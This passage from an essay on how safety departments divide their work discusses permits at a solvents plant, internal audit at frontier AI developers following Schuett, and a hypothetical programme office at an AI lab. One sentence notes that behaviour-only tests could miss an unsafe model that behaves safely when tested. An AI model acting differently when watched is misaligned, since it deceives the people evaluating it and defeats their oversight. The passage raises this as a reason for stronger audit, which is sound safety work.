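Some of a safety department's work is useful but belongs to somebody else. At the solvents plant, an adviser spends 25 hours a week writing permits that the shift supervisors should write. The supervisors could write them alongside him for a month, then on their own while he checks one in ten. If checking a permit takes as long as writing one, this would free 22.5 hours of his week for site walks, and the supervisors would have to look at the tanks again.

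The supervisors now need at least 25 extra hours a week, and probably more, because the adviser took over partly for being quicker. Provan asks whether companies that add a half-hour inspection to someone's day also remove half an hour of other work. If the plant doesn't, the supervisors will sign permits without visiting the tanks, and the permits will get less attention than when the adviser handled them.

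Provan also argues that autonomy has to come with capability, and he wouldn't give people autonomy unless he was confident they could make good decisions. A supervisor who has never tested a tank for vapour needs training before he can issue permits.

Responsibility can also end up with the worker instead of the manager. Lingard reports a complaint from the construction industry that some companies make workers read and sign long method statements so that they are easier to blame after an accident. Handing a task back to a manager returns ownership only if that manager also controls the money and the schedule.

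The evidence for this remedy is thin. Consultants and executives favour it, and one small survey linked decentralised responsibility with fewer injuries. The Ministry of Defence's letters to its duty holders after the Nimrod crash are a sensible model for making a named person responsible for a risk.

### The three lines model and internal audit

An organisation that returns responsibility for risk to line managers still has to decide who checks them. In the three lines model, which is popular in banking, operations are responsible for the risks of what they do. Specialists in areas such as safety and compliance help, monitor and challenge them. Internal auditors check whether both groups are managing risk properly, and report to the board of directors instead of to senior managers.

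*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) explains that the model is meant to stop departments from duplicating work or leaving gaps between them. The model also makes one kind of expansion easy to spot, because an adviser who writes permits is clearly doing operations' job.

Most listed companies use some version of the model. Schuett cites studies that link internal audit to better financial performance, stronger internal controls and less fraud, but these links are only correlations, and none involves accident rates. A British parliamentary commission on banking concluded in 2013 that the model had given banks a false sense of security, because responsibilities had blurred and risk and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the traders.

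Schuett argues that companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic need internal auditors because their methods for assessing risk are new and some are probably flawed. A developer may not test for a dangerous ability. Its laboratory tests may poorly predict how a model behaves in the real world. During development, the people testing a model often also built it and want to release it. A test that looks only at behaviour could miss an unsafe model that behaves safely when tested.

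An auditor could ask how the company chose its tests, sit in on the meeting where researchers interpret a worrying result, and find out whether staff follow the safety framework or treat it as a formality. The board would then have a source of information besides the executives it oversees. Schuett mentions OpenAI's directors, who reportedly felt that Sam Altman had withheld information from them before they dismissed him in 2023. Schuett admits that it is hard to say whether an auditor would have changed anything. Employees could also take concerns to the auditors, who don't report to the managers those concerns might be about.

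One objection to internal audit is that auditors also want documents and meetings. Schuett accepts that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on auditors skilled enough to recognise a bad practice. A frontier safety team may already have to explain the same test to an advisory group, a board committee, a regulator and an outside evaluator, and an internal auditor would be the fifth.

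Schuett describes a partial answer called combined assurance, in which the head of audit coordinates everyone who checks the company and relies on their work where possible. The safety team could then put its evidence in one file for all five to use, and answer most questions once. But if each reviewer relies on another, nobody may have read the evidence, as with the Nimrod safety case, so the auditor would have to re-examine a few tests herself.

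Internal audit is most likely to be worth its cost if it replaces some existing checks and the board asks the auditors to look for work that could stop as well as work that is missing.

### A launch at an invented AI developer

Other coordination is useful but needs no safety expertise. A programme office, which is a team that keeps schedules, tracks documents and chases people for them, can take it over. This would give specialists more time for safety work and perhaps reduce delay as well. At Bourrier's plant A1, a well-staffed planning centre did such work well, but no published study has tested the idea at an AI developer.

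Suppose an AI developer has a safety team of eight people who work a total of 320 hours a week. They run the launch calendar, write the system card, test the model and recommend whether to release it. The company then sets up a programme office with three staff, who work a total of 120 hours a week. The table shows how the safety team's week changes.

| Safety team's work | Hours before | Hours after | What the programme office takes over |
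|---|---|---|---|
| Launch calendar | 60 | 10 | Setting dates, booking reviews and chasing late teams |
| System card | 110 | 60 | Collecting results, editing and getting approvals |
| Answering the programme office's questions | 0 | 20 | Nothing |
| Testing and the release recommendation | 150 | 230 | Nothing |

The safety team gains 80 hours a week for testing and judgement, and the company pays for 120 hours of programme managers' time. The change is worth making if an hour of a specialist's time is worth more than an hour and a half of a programme manager's. It also removes a conflict of interest, because a team that runs the calendar has to disrupt its own schedule whenever it recommends a delay.

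Writing the system card is the hardest task to divide. A programme manager can collect the results and fix the layout, but the safety team should write every sentence about how serious a risk is. An editor may change "we could not rule this out" to "we found no evidence of this" without realising that the meaning has changed.

Handing over the calendar is harder than it looks, because the specialist who kept it was learning from it. In the last launch, an engineer asked her to move the final training run back by four days. When she asked why, he said his team was retraining the model to refuse fewer harmless questions. The biological weapons tests had used the earlier version, so she had the safety team repeat them. A programme manager who got the same request would be doing her job well if she just moved everything else back by four days, but the system card would then describe tests of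 a model that the company wasn't releasing.

The company can require teams to tell safety staff about any change to a model after testing begins. That would catch the retraining, but it wouldn't catch problems nobody had thought to write a rule for. The calendar keeper also noticed that one team had stopped answering messages, and that a filter was "nearly ready" for the third week running. Keeping the calendar gave her a reason to call everyone, and they got used to telling her things. Eastern's health physicists gained information and authority through their chores in much the same way.

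The safety team keeps ten hours for the calendar to preserve some of this. One specialist attends the weekly planning meeting, reads the list of changes and can ask anyone about them. She doesn't take the minutes or chase late documents. If the company also cuts those ten hours because the programme office "has the calendar", the change will look even more efficient, and the loss may go unnoticed until somebody tests the wrong model.

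### Supporting how people adapt

Unless somebody decides what the extra 80 hours are for, more paperwork will probably fill them. In 2020, Provan and colleagues proposed in detail how safety professionals could spend their time. They contrast two ways of managing safety. Under "centralised control", an organisation writes a plan and gets people to conform to it. Under "guided adaptability", it also writes a plan, but expects it to be incomplete and revises it as people learn what the work requires.

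At the solvents plant, an adviser might watch fitters open a flange and notice that one crew loosens the bolts on the far side first, so that any trapped liquid sprays away from them. The procedure doesn't mention this. Another crew skips the drain check when it is short-staffed. An adviser who only enforced the procedure would report the second crew and might not notice what the first was doing. Under the proposal, she would help the other crews learn the first crew's method. She would stop the second crew from skipping the check, then try to get that crew another fitter.

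Provan and colleagues list seven activities for safety professionals:

- exploring everyday work
- supporting good local practices
- reducing conflicts between safety, cost and production, and getting people and money moved to where they are needed
- passing information between departments
- working out what could go wrong in future
- helping managers decide when to give up production for safety
- helping people learn from ordinary work as well as from accidents

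The proposal would keep the most valuable part of coordination. Safety staff in different departments would form a second communication network, which could pass on warnings that had stalled in the normal hierarchy. They would also celebrate decisions that usually look like failures, such as including the cost of safety in a bid and losing the contract as a result.

Guided adaptability could also expand the safety function a great deal. Someone has to keep a list of the specialists and critical equipment that the organisation could move in an emergency, and negotiate with the managers who would lose them, which is close to the adviser allocating the crane. Provan and colleagues also say that guided adaptability builds on centralised control, whose eight activities include audits, incident reports and writing controls. A department that adds the seven new activities without dropping any of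 the eight will have fifteen.

They acknowledge that the proposal is tentative and probably doesn't describe what safety professionals do now. It would need people with different skills, and managers willing to pay someone to question their decisions. An earlier paper, *Caught in the middle* (Provan and Woods, 2019), applies similar ideas to major accidents in aerospace and the oil and gas industry. These cases illustrate how the ideas might have helped, but it is easier to see which warning mattered when you know how the accident happened.

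The solvents plant could try a small version. Once the supervisors have taken back the permits, the adviser could spend the 22.5 hours watching jobs and talking to crews, and the plant manager could give him no other work for six months. She could then ask him to list the hazards he had found that no form had recorded, and check how many had been fixed.
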